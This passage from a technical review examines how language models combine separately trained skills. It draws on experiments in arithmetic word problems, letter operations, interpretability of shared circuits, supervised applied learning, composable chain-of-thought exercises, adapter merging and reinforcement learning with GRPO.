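Difficulty also mattered. Training only on easier problems lowered the score on harder analysis problems by 4.3 points, whereas training only on harder problems raised the score on easier ones by 9.1. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* similarly found that practice on combined tasks improved the separate skills more readily than practice on separate skills improved the combined tasks. *Atomic MathReasoner* (2026) points out, in response to Kuang and colleagues, that separating abilities does not determine how to combine them for a new problem. Its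 method trains a small add-on to the model for each ability and chooses a combination of add-ons for each problem.

### Conditions for successful transfer

Isolated training helped most clearly in arithmetic and letter operations, where the model could perform each step of the combined task in the format it was trained on. A matching format is probably not enough, though, because Huang and colleagues' skill-trained models still made mistakes in addition, where the formats did match.

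A complete written state matters more as tasks get longer. GSM8K solutions provide only part of it. They record each intermediate result but not what remains to be done, so the model has to work out the next step from the question. In the letter task, the next operation is always at the front of the list. This may be why a skill transferred so easily there, and it is a reason not to expect the same scores on word problems.

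Practice on combined tasks made the largest difference in the letter experiments. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned separately to recall facts and to use facts given in the prompt, without practice combining the two. On questions that required both, it did far worse than a model trained directly on such questions, which scored 90.3%. Combined practice can help even when it leaves out the skill in question, as the results with missing operations show. It can also take place alongside the isolated exercises, since GPT2-Large also improved when it trained on everything at once. But it should not teach a competing way of doing the same step, as the replayed word problems did in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

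An experimenter could separate the effects of format and order by running four versions of that experiment. The exercises would show either partial products or direct results, and the word problems would come during or after the exercises. But Liu and Low's model could not learn long multiplication from direct results, so there the experimenter could match the formats only by rewriting the word problems to show partial products.

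## What happens inside a network when skills are combined

The experiments described so far compare a model's training with its answers. Several internal faults could produce the same wrong answer, so some researchers look inside the network for the cause.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms it. Activations are the numbers that pass through the layers, and a circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation. To find out what a component does, researchers often use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other and check whether the answer changes.

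There are three main explanations for why a skill that works in exercises might fail in a combined task:

| Explanation | In the sprint problem | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is tied to its prompt format | The model has a circuit for 12 × 43.5, but the story does not activate it | The circuit is as active as in the exercise and the product is still wrong |
| The intermediate result is not available where the skill needs it | The circuit for converting metres works, but the 522 does not reach it | The conversion still fails when the experimenter supplies the 522 to the circuit |
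| The model learned separate circuits | Exercises and word problems use different multiplication circuits, and practice improved only one | Disabling the circuit used in exercises also ruins multiplication in word problems |

More than one of these may be true of the same model.

### One adder for numbers and variables

The clearest evidence of a shared circuit comes from a two-layer transformer, which is small enough to analyze in detail. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained it on sequences such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?. The network has to look up b and then add modulo 59, which means subtracting 59 from any sum of 59 or more. Here the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. Other sequences added two plain numbers or two variables.

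The researchers left about 30% of the 3,481 possible number pairs out of training in every form. If they left out 1 + 3, they also left out c + 3 with c = 1. The trained network got 99.4% of a test set of such cases right.

They then traced how it did this. In the second layer, attention from the equals sign goes to the two numbers to be added, whether these stand in the sum itself or in an earlier assignment. The network's only MLP comes next, and its input is almost the same for b + 4 with b = 3 as for 3 + 4. Finally, they ran this part of the network alone, feeding the MLP the internal vectors for two numbers with no sequence and no variable to look up. It added 99.94% of all pairs correctly, which is all but two. Since an MLP that gets the same input must give the same output, the network can't have had a second adder for variables. (With only one MLP, it had little room for one.)

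Within about 5,000 training steps, the network learned to add plain numbers almost perfectly, but attention from the equals sign still ignored any variable in the sum. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, that attention began to pick up variables too, and accuracy on sequences containing them jumped. Until then, the network had a working adder that did not receive variables as input, which matches the second explanation in the table.

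Sums with variables were part of the training, so this is not spontaneous transfer. The network mastered two-variable sums only if there was at least one for every five plain sums. However, it mainly learned from them how to look up variables. Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network that can already add, the first training step on one-variable sums mostly strengthens the link between a variable and its assigned number. Something similar may explain why Liang and colleagues' chains of letter operations helped even with an operation that the chains left out.

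### Equations and word problems

Pretrained models have many MLPs and could have learned the same arithmetic in several of them. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) first separated planning from calculation by asking models for an expression, such as 12 × (50/60), instead of a number. Without a chain of thought, the models were better at writing the expression than at calculating it. Chain of thought raised their accuracy by an average of 58.7 points on calculation, but only 6.7 points on setting up problems with letters in place of numbers.

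The researchers then looked inside Llama-3 8B as it answered simple word problems in a single step. Information about the operation reaches the last token before the answer in layers 13 and 14, and information about the numbers reaches it in layers 15 and 16. The calculation starts at about layer 18. Copying activations from a problem whose answer is x − y into a problem about 5 + 3 changed the model's preferred answer from 8 to 2. The later layers can therefore carry out an operation that the model worked out from a different problem, even one without numbers.

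*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compared word problems with bare equations and Python code. For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers of Llama-3 8B by their effect on the answer, then selected those that ranked high in all three. They replaced the activations of all other neurons in those layers with average values. For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer were enough for nearly full performance. Disabling the shared neurons quickly ruined the arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random ones had little effect. This is strong evidence against separate circuits for each format, at least for short calculations in the later layers.

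They also collected calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit. But most of the patterns they identified in the shared addition neurons concern the result, such as its digits, rather than the numbers being added, so the copied activations may have contained the answer. The corrections they describe also copy activations from word problems or code into bare equations, whereas skill transfer would have to go from bare equations to word problems.

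Even with shared neurons, the format of a prompt can greatly affect accuracy. Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model that Naganna and colleagues tested, solved 21.0% of 2,520 multiplications when written as bare equations, 48.2% as word problems and 73.3% as Python code.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, found another large gap when they wrote problems such as 44 + 22 in words. Across 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, median accuracy was 87.4% with digits, 36.4% with English words and 6.8% with Italian words. For each model and format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced the answer. The sets for digits and English words had about a quarter of their neurons in common, where two random sets would share about 1%. Models with more overlap did better on the English problems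 (a correlation of 0.75).

The same held for single problems. When a problem written in words barely engaged a model's digit circuit, the model almost always answered incorrectly. This suggests that the skill is tied to its format, because a model with a good separate circuit for number words would have solved some problems without the digit circuit. But the models also failed on many problems that did engage the digit circuit, so format cannot be the whole explanation. These results are compatible with the larger overlap in the Llama models, since Naganna and colleagues looked for shared neurons only in problems the model had solved.

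### Combining two facts without written steps

A network may also store a skill in the wrong layers. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts and on questions that combine two of them, such as "Who is the teacher of A's father?" Training included 2,000 of the facts only on their own, never in a combined question. The network eventually learned to use these facts for the first step of a question (finding A's father), but when it needed one for the second step (finding the father's teacher), its accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long it was trained.

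The reason is the order of the layers. In a two-step question, the lower layers identify the father, B, by layer 5, and the layers above must then retrieve his teacher, C. But when the network practises "B's teacher is C" by itself, the lower layers already retrieve C, and the upper layers only pass it to the output. The upper layers therefore never learn the fact, although the two-step question requires them to retrieve it.

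Two tests support this account. In the first, the researchers replaced the activations for the intermediate person with activations for the same person taken from another fact. Late in training, the answer usually stayed correct, so the intermediate result was present in a usable form. In the second, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as activations instead of words, and accuracy on the questions the model had been failing improved substantially.

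Zhang and colleagues also found a simpler remedy, in which the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four. Whatever the network learns about a fact is then available for both steps. Accuracy rose to 97% on questions where only the second fact had been practised alone, and to 84% where both facts had been. With real facts from Wikidata in ordinary sentences, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

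Writing down the intermediate result should have much the same effect, because the written word enters the network again at the bottom layer. That would explain why Liang and colleagues' models did so much worse without written steps. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the model writes "522" before converting it, so an unavailable intermediate result is unlikely to explain most of the failures. Unit conversion is a partial exception, because the model does not write down the ratio between the units.

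Large pretrained models may not work through the steps in such a strict order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examines questions that a model gets wrong even though it knows every fact involved. It attributes these failures to weak recall of the later facts in the early layers and to the final answer not standing out from the intermediate ones in the deep layers. On this account, the depth at which the model stores a fact matters less than whether the two-step question triggers enough recall.

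Some large models combine facts internally. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) tested Google's Gemma-2-27B on puzzles in which the linking concept is never stated. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model reached high accuracy, apparently by forming the missing concept first.

A model's ability to combine facts in this way probably depends partly on how much it has trained on combined questions. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) concludes that models can learn this skill, but only from a lot of data. The improvement can also be sudden. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer that guessed at random among distracting statements for a long time, then jumped to 100% accuracy.

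### Skills learned in reverse or in parallel

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026), by Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that a skill is one procedure that the model either uses or does not, as the explanations so far assume. They trained small transformers (about 10.6 million parameters), each on one of four tasks: adding four numbers, multiplying a long number by a single digit, comparing two numbers, or sorting four numbers. Throughout training, they measured the error rate separately for each part of the task, such as each digit of a sum.

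People add from right to left because each column needs the carry from the column to its right, but the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. This order held even when the training answers were written backwards, which should have made it easier to start with the units. In multiplication, the networks learned from both ends of the number at once.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the order to correlations in the training data. If the numbers are random, knowing that one of them ends in 9 doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other numbers make every last digit equally likely. But a number that starts with 9 makes a high thousands digit more likely. A single input digit has mutual information with a digit of the sum, meaning that knowing one helps predict the other, only when both are first digits. Once a network can predict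 the carry into the thousands, the hundreds digits become informative too, and so on down to the last digit. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the network failed to learn any of the lower digits, even after 400,000 steps.

Parts learned at the same time interfered with each other. The sorting networks sometimes mixed up the digits of two numbers, which could turn 6589 and 6682 into 6582 and 6689. The researchers tested this on pairs of numbers that differ only in the hundreds and units digits. When both digits gave the same order, as in 6582 and 6689, 3.61% of answers contained such mixing errors. When they gave opposite orders, as in 6589 and 6682, the rate was 6.63%. The total error rate on ordinary test problems was only 1.7%, so a standard test would have hidden most of the weakness.

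A model can therefore score well on exercises without having a procedure that works as well on other inputs. This might help explain the addition errors of Huang and colleagues' skill-trained model, whose exercises and word problems had the same format. It wrote 553,699 instead of 546,499, and 802,900 instead of 817,900. In both answers, the first digit and at least the last two are correct and the errors are in the middle, as one might expect if the model had learned the outer digits best. Two sums are far too few to establish this, but a program could check all the answers for the same pattern.

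### From small networks to large ones

Zhao and colleagues also found this learning order beyond very small networks, in networks with 20 and 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that they fine-tuned. It persisted when the training answers included written steps. Their evidence from larger models is weaker. Ten open models lost accuracy on GSM8K problems when extra clauses added more numbers to a sum, often because they left out a number or counted one twice. But longer sums leave more room for error however a model learned addition, so this decline does not show that these models learned it in the same piecemeal way.

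Experiments on small networks sometimes predict the behaviour of large ones better than experiments on medium-sized networks do. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), results on artificial tasks for networks with under 100 million parameters correctly predicted how certain changes in architecture would affect models with up to 8 billion. Comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters, with a tenth of the training data or less, missed most of these effects. These findings are about architecture and don't show whether a particular skill transfers.

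Llama-3 8B's shared arithmetic neurons are a counterpart to the shared adder in Exoo and colleagues' tiny network. The rule that a fact practised alone fails as a second step is harder to extend to pretrained models. It comes from networks trained from scratch, whereas a pretrained model has already seen many of its facts and operations in combination.

None of these studies tracks a pretrained model through skill training, and most examine calculations done in a single step rather than a written method such as partial products. One could test Huang and colleagues' models directly by copying activations from the bare exercise 12 × 43.5 into the sprint problem at the point where the product begins. If the model then wrote out the partial products and got 522, it would already have had the skill, and the format of the word problem would have kept it inactive. If nothing changed, one could disable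 the neurons that matter most in the exercises. Unchanged accuracy on the word problems would then point to separate circuits.

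## Supervised training that teaches a model to apply its skills

If a model has learned a better way of multiplying but doesn't use it in word problems, the obvious remedy is to train it on word problems whose solutions use that method. Huang and colleagues call this applied learning. They tried it both alone and after skill training, a sequence they call hierarchical curriculum learning. Yin and colleagues instead changed the skill exercises so that models learn to continue from an earlier step without ever training on a combined task.

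### Rewriting the solutions to word problems

Applied learning needs solutions that show the skills step by step. A program can make these from ordinary solutions:

1. Take a word problem and its solution from the GSM8K training set.
2. Find every segment of the solution that uses one of the skills.
3. Pass each segment to the program that writes the answers to the exercises.
4. Put the new version in place of the old one.

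In Huang and colleagues' example, a solution gives the total length of some ribbon as 12 × 37 = 448 cm. The program replaces this with

12 × 37 = 12 × (30 + 7) = 12 × 30 + 12 × 7 = 360 + 84 = 444,

and leaves the words around it alone. Here it also corrects a wrong product. The four steps would not correct a later calculation that used the 448, but a few such errors probably do little harm. When Liang and colleagues deleted or falsified one step in about half of LLaMA-2's training solutions, its GSM8K score fell only from 39.1% to 37.7%.

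Unit conversions are less straightforward because GSM8K solutions usually don't show them, so there is no segment to replace. The published example is the harder version of the sprint problem with the conversion written out, so Huang and colleagues seem to have changed the numbers and units in their training problems too. Elsewhere they say they sampled the values in this data uniformly.

If the rewritten problems had longer numbers and more conversions, the model practiced on problems like those in the harder tests, while the baseline, trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, did not. That difference could affect the comparison. A fairer baseline would train on the same rewritten problems with one-step solutions.

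### How much each stage adds

Both models improved greatly on the harder problems. These are the zero-shot scores for one skill at a time:

| Model and skill | Supervised fine-tuning | Applied learning alone | Skill training, then applied learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, arithmetic | 13.60% | 24.66% | 28.06% |
| LLaMA-2, units | 6.03% | 18.86% | 20.68% |
| Mistral, arithmetic | 20.41% | 32.65% | 36.56% |
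| Mistral, units | 21.55% | 37.93% | 40.51% |

The paper's text gives LLaMA-2's best arithmetic score as 28.76%, but its table gives 28.06%. The table is probably right, because 165 correct answers out of 588 is 28.06%, and no whole number of correct answers would give 28.76%.

The new format also appeared. In the problem about the shoe salesman, both versions of the model with applied learning wrote 31 × 25 = 31 × 20 + 31 × 5 = 620 + 155 = 775, while the model with skill training alone wrote only the product.

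Most of the gain came from applied learning. LLaMA-2 solved 80 of the arithmetic problems after supervised fine-tuning, 145 after applied learning and 165 after both stages, so applied learning without the exercises accounted for 65 of the 85 additional correct answers. For Mistral, it accounted for 72 of 95. In unit conversion, the exercises added only two or three correct answers out of 116.

Skill learning probably helps, but it contributed about a quarter of the gain in arithmetic and less in units, so Huang and colleagues overstate its role when they call it indispensable. With skill learning added, LLaMA-2 solved 20 more arithmetic problems, a gain of 3.4 points, which is about the margin of error by Wang's rule of thumb. However, the two-stage models scored higher in 15 of 16 comparisons on the harder sets. The clearest gain is on the original GSM8K, where LLaMA-2 scored 41.77% with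 applied learning alone and 48.36% with both stages, a difference of 6.6 points with a margin of error of about 2.7. Mistral gained only 1.3 points.

The two-stage model's gain is more likely to have come from better arithmetic, as in Gangwar and colleagues' experiments with smaller models, than from extra practice on the word problems replayed during its exercises. The unit exercises included a larger proportion of replayed problems but raised LLaMA-2's score on the original problems by only one point.

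Individual answers suggest that the exercises help the model calculate accurately. In the problem about Jill's salary, as in the milk problem, the model trained only with applied learning splits the product correctly but miscalculates one part. It writes 1,216 × 600 = 731,600 instead of 729,600, so its final answer is 2,000 too high. The two-stage model gets every step right.

When Huang and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 on both skills together, its two-stage score was 25.85% in arithmetic and 23.27% in unit conversion. It solved 13 fewer arithmetic problems and three more unit problems than when it was trained on one skill at a time. Huang and colleagues suggest that better arithmetic helped with the conversions, which is plausible, but a difference of three problems is too small to establish it.

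LLaMA-2's accuracy levelled off after fewer than 200,000 tokens of applied learning, whereas skill training took more than 600,000. If a rewritten problem takes about 200 tokens, 200,000 tokens is roughly 1,000 problems. Skill training needs more data, but its exercises are much easier to produce than the solved word problems used in applied learning.

### Other kinds of problem

All the applied-learning data came from GSM8K, so Huang and colleagues checked whether the format would carry over to other datasets. They give example answers but no scores. In one SVAMP problem, workers harvest 66 sacks a day with 28 oranges in each. The baseline writes 66 × 28 = 1,808, and the two-stage model writes 1,320 + 528 = 1,848, which is correct.

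An example from MathQA, another collection of word problems, shows the limits of this. An article sells for 1,620 rupees at a profit of 25%. The two-stage model multiplies 1,620 by 25/100 by adding the partial products 250 + 150 + 5 + 0, and gives a profit of 405. The arithmetic is right, but profit is normally a percentage of the cost, so the cost was 1,296 rupees and the profit 324. The baseline makes the same mistake in one step. The two-stage model also uses partial products in physics questions, except for the expression that it wrongly sets equal to the gas constant. Huang and colleagues call this selective adaptation to an unfamiliar input, the power 10⁻⁶, but the model may just lack a method for such numbers.

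### Effects on the skills themselves

Applied learning also changed how well the model did the bare exercises:

| Exercise | Untrained | Applied learning alone | Skill training alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.84% | 74.03% | 97.54% | 98.59% |
| Simple multiplication | 51.65% | 52.32% | 95.75% | 82.27% |
| Complex multiplication | 22.91% | 40.72% | 93.45% | 93.82% |
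| Simple division | 70.67% | 78.94% | 78.19% | 81.20% |

Word problems that show the steps evidently teach some long multiplication, though far less than the exercises do. Addition and subtraction scores fell by 2.8 points after applied learning, although the paper's text says that every operation improved.

Training on word problems after the exercises mostly preserved the model's skills, but accuracy on simple multiplication fell from 95.75% to 82.27%. Most of the new errors are in the order of magnitude, such as 2.61 × 0.01 = 0.00261 instead of 0.0261. Huang and colleagues attribute them to their uniform sampling of values, which made multiplication by a number with one significant digit rare in the rewritten problems. They conclude that training on word problems protects a skill only if the problems use the operations in similar proportions to the exercises.

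The model must do simple multiplications more reliably as steps in a long calculation than as separate questions, unless the separate questions are much harder. Every complex multiplication contains at least two simple ones. If the model got each of those right 82% of the time, independently, it could get at most 68% of the complex ones right, but it scored 93.82%. The rewritten solutions gave it plenty of practice with 31 × 20 as a step but little with 2.61 × 0.01 as a whole question. Mixing some of the old exercises into the second stage might prevent the loss of accuracy on separate questions.

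### Exercises that leave room for an earlier step

Yin and colleagues assume that worked solutions to combined tasks are expensive. Their test task gives the model a string of letters and a constant. The model must find the letter that follows the string's last letter in the alphabet, convert it to its ASCII code, and multiply the code by the constant. If the string ends in z and the constant is 5, the next letter is a (the alphabet starts again), its code is 97, and the answer is 485.

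Let q be the question, t₁ the written solution to the first part and t₂ the solution to the second. The probability that the model writes both is

p(t₁, t₂ | q) = p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁).

Ordinary exercises train the first factor but not the second.

Composable chain of thought, their remedy, inserts something in the place of t₁. For tasks with two skills, a program picks one of two versions of each exercise at random:

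- In the opening version, a tag marking a first step follows the question, and the model learns to write its solution after the tag.
- In the closing version, the question is followed by a first-step tag around a string of random letters and then by a tag marking the last step. The model learns to write the same solution after that.

The string of random letters is 0.5 to 1.5 times as long as the solution. It is part of the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to write random letters. Each skill appears in both versions, so a model can use it first or last, and the program needs no information about which skills will later occur together.

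At test time, the experimenter adds the first-step tag to the question and lets the model write until it stops, then adds the last-step tag and lets it continue. For problems that need three skills, the experimenter adds the last-step tag once more. The experimenter must therefore know in advance how many steps each problem has.

There are two ways to get both skills into one model. The multitask version trains one copy on both sets of exercises. The merged version trains a separate copy on each and combines their weights as

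θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀) + (1 − α)(θ₂ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ and θ₂ for the weights after training on each skill. Yin and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 on a validation set for each task. If that set contained combined problems, the merged models had a little help from the task they were supposed to solve unseen.

### Where the method works and where it fails

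The exercises were few, with 100 for finding the next letter, 100 for multiplication and 500 for joining letters taken from a list of names. The scores on combined tasks were:

| Model and version | Exercises | Next letter, then multiplication | Joining, then next letter | Joining, then multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, multitask | Ordinary | 3.6% | 60.9% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multitask | Composable | 96.3% | 63.3% | 74.3% |
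| Qwen2.5-7B, merged | Ordinary | 70.4% | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, merged | Composable | 95.4% | 19.2% | 75.4% |
| LLaMA-2, multitask | Ordinary | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-2, multitask | Composable | 18.7% | 6.5% | 3.1% |
| LLaMA-2, merged | Ordinary | 2.0% | 12.5% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA-2, merged | Composable | 16.0% | 19.1% | 3.0% |

The rise from 3.6% to 96.3% is spontaneous transfer, since the model trained on no combined task. But the other two gains of Qwen's multitask version are about two points each, within the margin of error. On joining and multiplication together, the model had hardly any room to improve. Trained on one skill at a time, it got 77.3% of the joining exercises and 99.7% of the multiplications right, so the product rule predicts about 77% for the combination.

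LLaMA-2 had far more room to improve. It got 77.0% of the joining exercises and 86.0% of the multiplications right. Multiplying those rates gives an expected score of 66% on problems that need both skills, but it scored about 3%. Training on composable exercises evidently doesn't make every model combine its skills.

Merging sometimes lowered scores. Qwen scored 19.2% with merging, against 54.8% with ordinary exercises. Only 17.7% of the merged model's answers contained both formats, and Yin and colleagues report that merged models often stop after the first step. Other answers use one skill twice or use the skills in the wrong order. The failure may have been specific to that merge, because the score on the same task rose to 46.2% when Yin and colleagues added a third skill that the task doesn't need.

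In the task where the score rose from 3.6% to 96.3%, the share of answers using both formats also rose, from 0% to 98.9%. But the ordinary model solved joining and multiplication 72.1% of the time, mostly without using both formats. Qwen's merged model with ordinary exercises used both formats in 99.4% of its answers on joining and next letter, yet got only 54.8% right.

Some of the benefit may come from the way the experimenter runs the test. The last-step tag makes the model write a second step, whereas the ordinary model can stop when it likes. A useful control would be to prompt the ordinary model to continue in the same way. The training must matter too, because the score depended heavily on the filler text even though the test procedure was the same. These are averages over the three tasks for Qwen's multitask version:

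| Text in place of the earlier step | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random letters | 78.0% |
| The exercise's own solution with its words shuffled | 75.4% |
| Random sentences mixed with sentences from the solution | 60.6% |
| Random sentences | 54.1% |
| The solution to another exercise in the same skill | 40.3% |

Surprisingly, the most realistic filler worked worst. Yin and colleagues suspect that a model trained with real solutions as filler learns to copy the earlier step instead of taking a new one, whereas random letters contain nothing useful to copy.

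The method also helped with three skills, raising the multitask score on the letter tasks from 82.3% to 86.7%. In a writing task that requires one sentence with both a literary and a rhetorical device, the share of sentences that another language model gave full marks rose from 42.0% to 49.0%.

### A test on competition mathematics

Yin and colleagues also tried their method on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For each of seven subjects, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100 to 400 problems, each written to practise one of five skills, such as solving equations. The overall score was 42.2% with solved examples in the prompt and no training, 44.6% after ordinary training and 46.5% after training on composable exercises.

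The 1.9-point advantage over ordinary training comes mostly from algebra, where scores rose from 60.7% to 65.0%, and intermediate algebra, where they rose from 23.8% to 28.3%. Scores fell slightly in number theory and prealgebra, and by two points in precalculus. The composable model was also given information that the ordinary one lacked. GPT-4o had labelled the skills each test problem requires, and the experimenters used the number of skills to decide how many steps to prompt for.

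This is a much looser test of combining skills than the letter tasks, because the skills overlap (algebra includes both "algebraic manipulation" and "algebraic expression") and the model may have seen similar combinations in pretraining. Yin and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

### Merging models that learned different skills

Merging could let developers share trained skills like software libraries, without sharing the training data. Most work on merging uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapter adds BAᵀ, the product of two thin matrices that together have far fewer numbers to train than W.

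The best-known positive result comes from Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*. They trained one adapter for Llama-7B on mathematics and another on programming, then added them up with a separate pair of weights for each layer:

ΔW = α₁B₁A₁ᵀ + α₂B₂A₂ᵀ.

They learned the α values from a small sample of the two training sets. They tested the models on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, and required each answer to be a Python program, which was then run. The original model solved 5.91% of the problems, the mathematics adapter 14.18%, the programming adapter 8.04% and the merged model 21.11%. A single model trained on both datasets solved 18.8%.

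Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the merged model must have combined its skills. The mathematics adapter added about 8 points to the original score and the programming adapter about 2, so together they solved at most about 16% of the problems, if each still solved every problem the original model could. At least 5% of the problems must then have needed both skills. The argument is sound under that assumption, but the prompts apparently included eight word problems solved with programs, so the model had examples of how to combine the two skills. The merged model's lead over joint training is only about as large as its margin of error. In another test, where the skills were three prompt formats, every merging method did worse than joint training.

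Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Position*. They trained one adapter on invented facts about who is married to whom and another on invented facts about who lives where, then asked where a person's spouse lives. With both adapters active, six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered 1% to 8.8% of the questions correctly, even when prompted to reason step by step.

They explain this with a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose A is married to B, who lives in C. One adapter produces B when the prompt contains A and "spouse", and the other produces C when it contains B and "lives in". A question about where A's spouse lives doesn't mention B, so it only partly matches what each adapter responds to. Summing the adapters then mixes two answers instead of using B to find C. The proof covers only one layer and one step. A deeper model that writes down B could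 in principle use the second adapter next, so the proof does not explain why step-by-step prompting failed.

Worked examples made the difference. Chen and colleagues added a set of other facts to the training data of both adapters, with step-by-step answers to questions that combined them. Accuracy on the original questions rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%. They then varied these bridging examples:

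| Bridging examples | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1–8.8% |
| In both adapters, with written steps | 73.5–95.1% |
| In both adapters, without written steps | 1–11.8% |
| In the adapter for marriages only | 8.8–12.7% |
| In the adapter for homes only | 10.8–35.3% |
| In both, partly about other relations, such as where someone studies | 43.1–92.2% |

The models evidently needed examples of looking up a fact and then using it, but the examples did not have to include the facts in question, and did not always have to use the same pair of relations. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that training on letter chains helped with an operation the chains left out.

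Merging adapters sometimes lowered accuracy in mathematics. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on GSM-Symbolic and another on a version with one extra clause per problem, then tested them together on problems with two extra clauses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68% without adapters and 34% with the average of the two. They suspect that the adapters, trained on solutions in plain language, suppressed the model's tendency to solve problems with code. A small general-purpose model improved from 5% to 10%. They also point out that GSM-Hard changes only the numbers in familiar problems, while extra clauses change the structure, so their result is compatible with that of Prabhakar and colleagues.

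The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that the gains from many merging methods shrink or disappear when a test requires new combinations of abilities. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports that models are easier to merge if each has trained on a mixture of objectives rather than just one. The bridging examples may work partly for this reason, since they give both adapters some training in common.

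### What each remedy assumes

The methods differ mainly in what the developer must already have:

| Method | Needed for training | Needed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Applied learning | Solved word problems with skill segments a program can find | Nothing extra |
| Skill training, then applied learning | The same, plus generated exercises | Nothing extra |
| Composable exercises | Solved exercises in each skill, with tags and filler | The number of steps |
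| Merged adapters with bridging examples | Exercises, plus solved combinations of other facts | The adapters and a way to combine them |

Applied learning is more practical for word problems, since thousands of solved problems already exist and a program can rewrite them. Composable exercises would be hard to use because nobody tells the model in advance that the sprint problem has three calculations. The model also has to plan, which multiplication exercises don't teach.

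Training on worked examples may not generalize far. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* used 180,000 examples to train a model directly on questions that combine remembered facts with facts in the prompt, compared with 88,000 and 3,000 for the separate skills. The model scored 90% on questions like those in training but 18% on a zero-shot test that differed more from them. More varied examples may help. When Liang and colleagues replaced some three-step chains with five-step ones, keeping the number of operations the same, accuracy on nine-step chains rose from 79.3% to 90.4%, although each five-step chain used at most two different operations.

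A developer may also have combined questions with final answers but no written solutions. Yin and colleagues used up to 500 such questions in rejection sampling fine-tuning. The model writes ten answers to each question, the experimenter keeps one that reaches the right result, and the model trains on the answers kept. The merged LLaMA-2 model trained with composable exercises improved from 16.0% to 72.0% on next letter and multiplication. The version trained with ordinary exercises fell from 2.0% to 0.0%, presumably because it produced almost no correct answers to learn from. Qwen2.5-7B already solved most of the joining and multiplication problems after training with either kind of exercise, and the method brought both multitask versions to between 88% and 89%.

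## Reinforcement learning on single skills and on combined tasks

Unlike rejection sampling fine-tuning, which discards a model's wrong answers, reinforcement learning also uses them. It needs only a program that checks the result, so researchers can apply it to both single operations and combined tasks.

Most of the experiments below use a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

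A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one answer in five is right, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer has an advantage of 2 and each wrong one has −0.5. If all five are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model can therefore learn to combine its skills only if some of its attempts already do so.

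### Operations on data structures

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by He, Li, Wang and Vitercik, directly compares training on single skills with training on combined tasks. Its tasks use data structures, which are ways of organizing data in a program. A single operation on the list [1, 2, 3] might insert 4 at position 2 (counting from 0), giving [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task could go on to delete the number at position 0, giving [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, giving [2, 5, 4, 3].

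The researchers draw each task as a dependency graph, in which every node is one use of a skill and an arrow leads from each step to any later step that needs its result. They distinguish three levels:

- A chain that repeats one skill, such as a series of insertions.
- A chain that mixes skills, here insertions and deletions.
- A graph whose branches split and merge, here the construction of a segment tree.

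A segment tree stores a summary of every part of a list. For [3, 1, 4, 2], the model would split the list in half, add up each half (4 and 6) and merge the results (10). In the actual task, the model keeps four numbers for each part instead of only the sum. When it merges two halves of a long list, it needs the left half's result, which it wrote down many steps earlier.

One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on single operations and another on combined tasks. Both were trained for 30 steps, with 128 problems per step and five answers per problem. The structures had 5 to 10 items in training and up to 30 in the tests.

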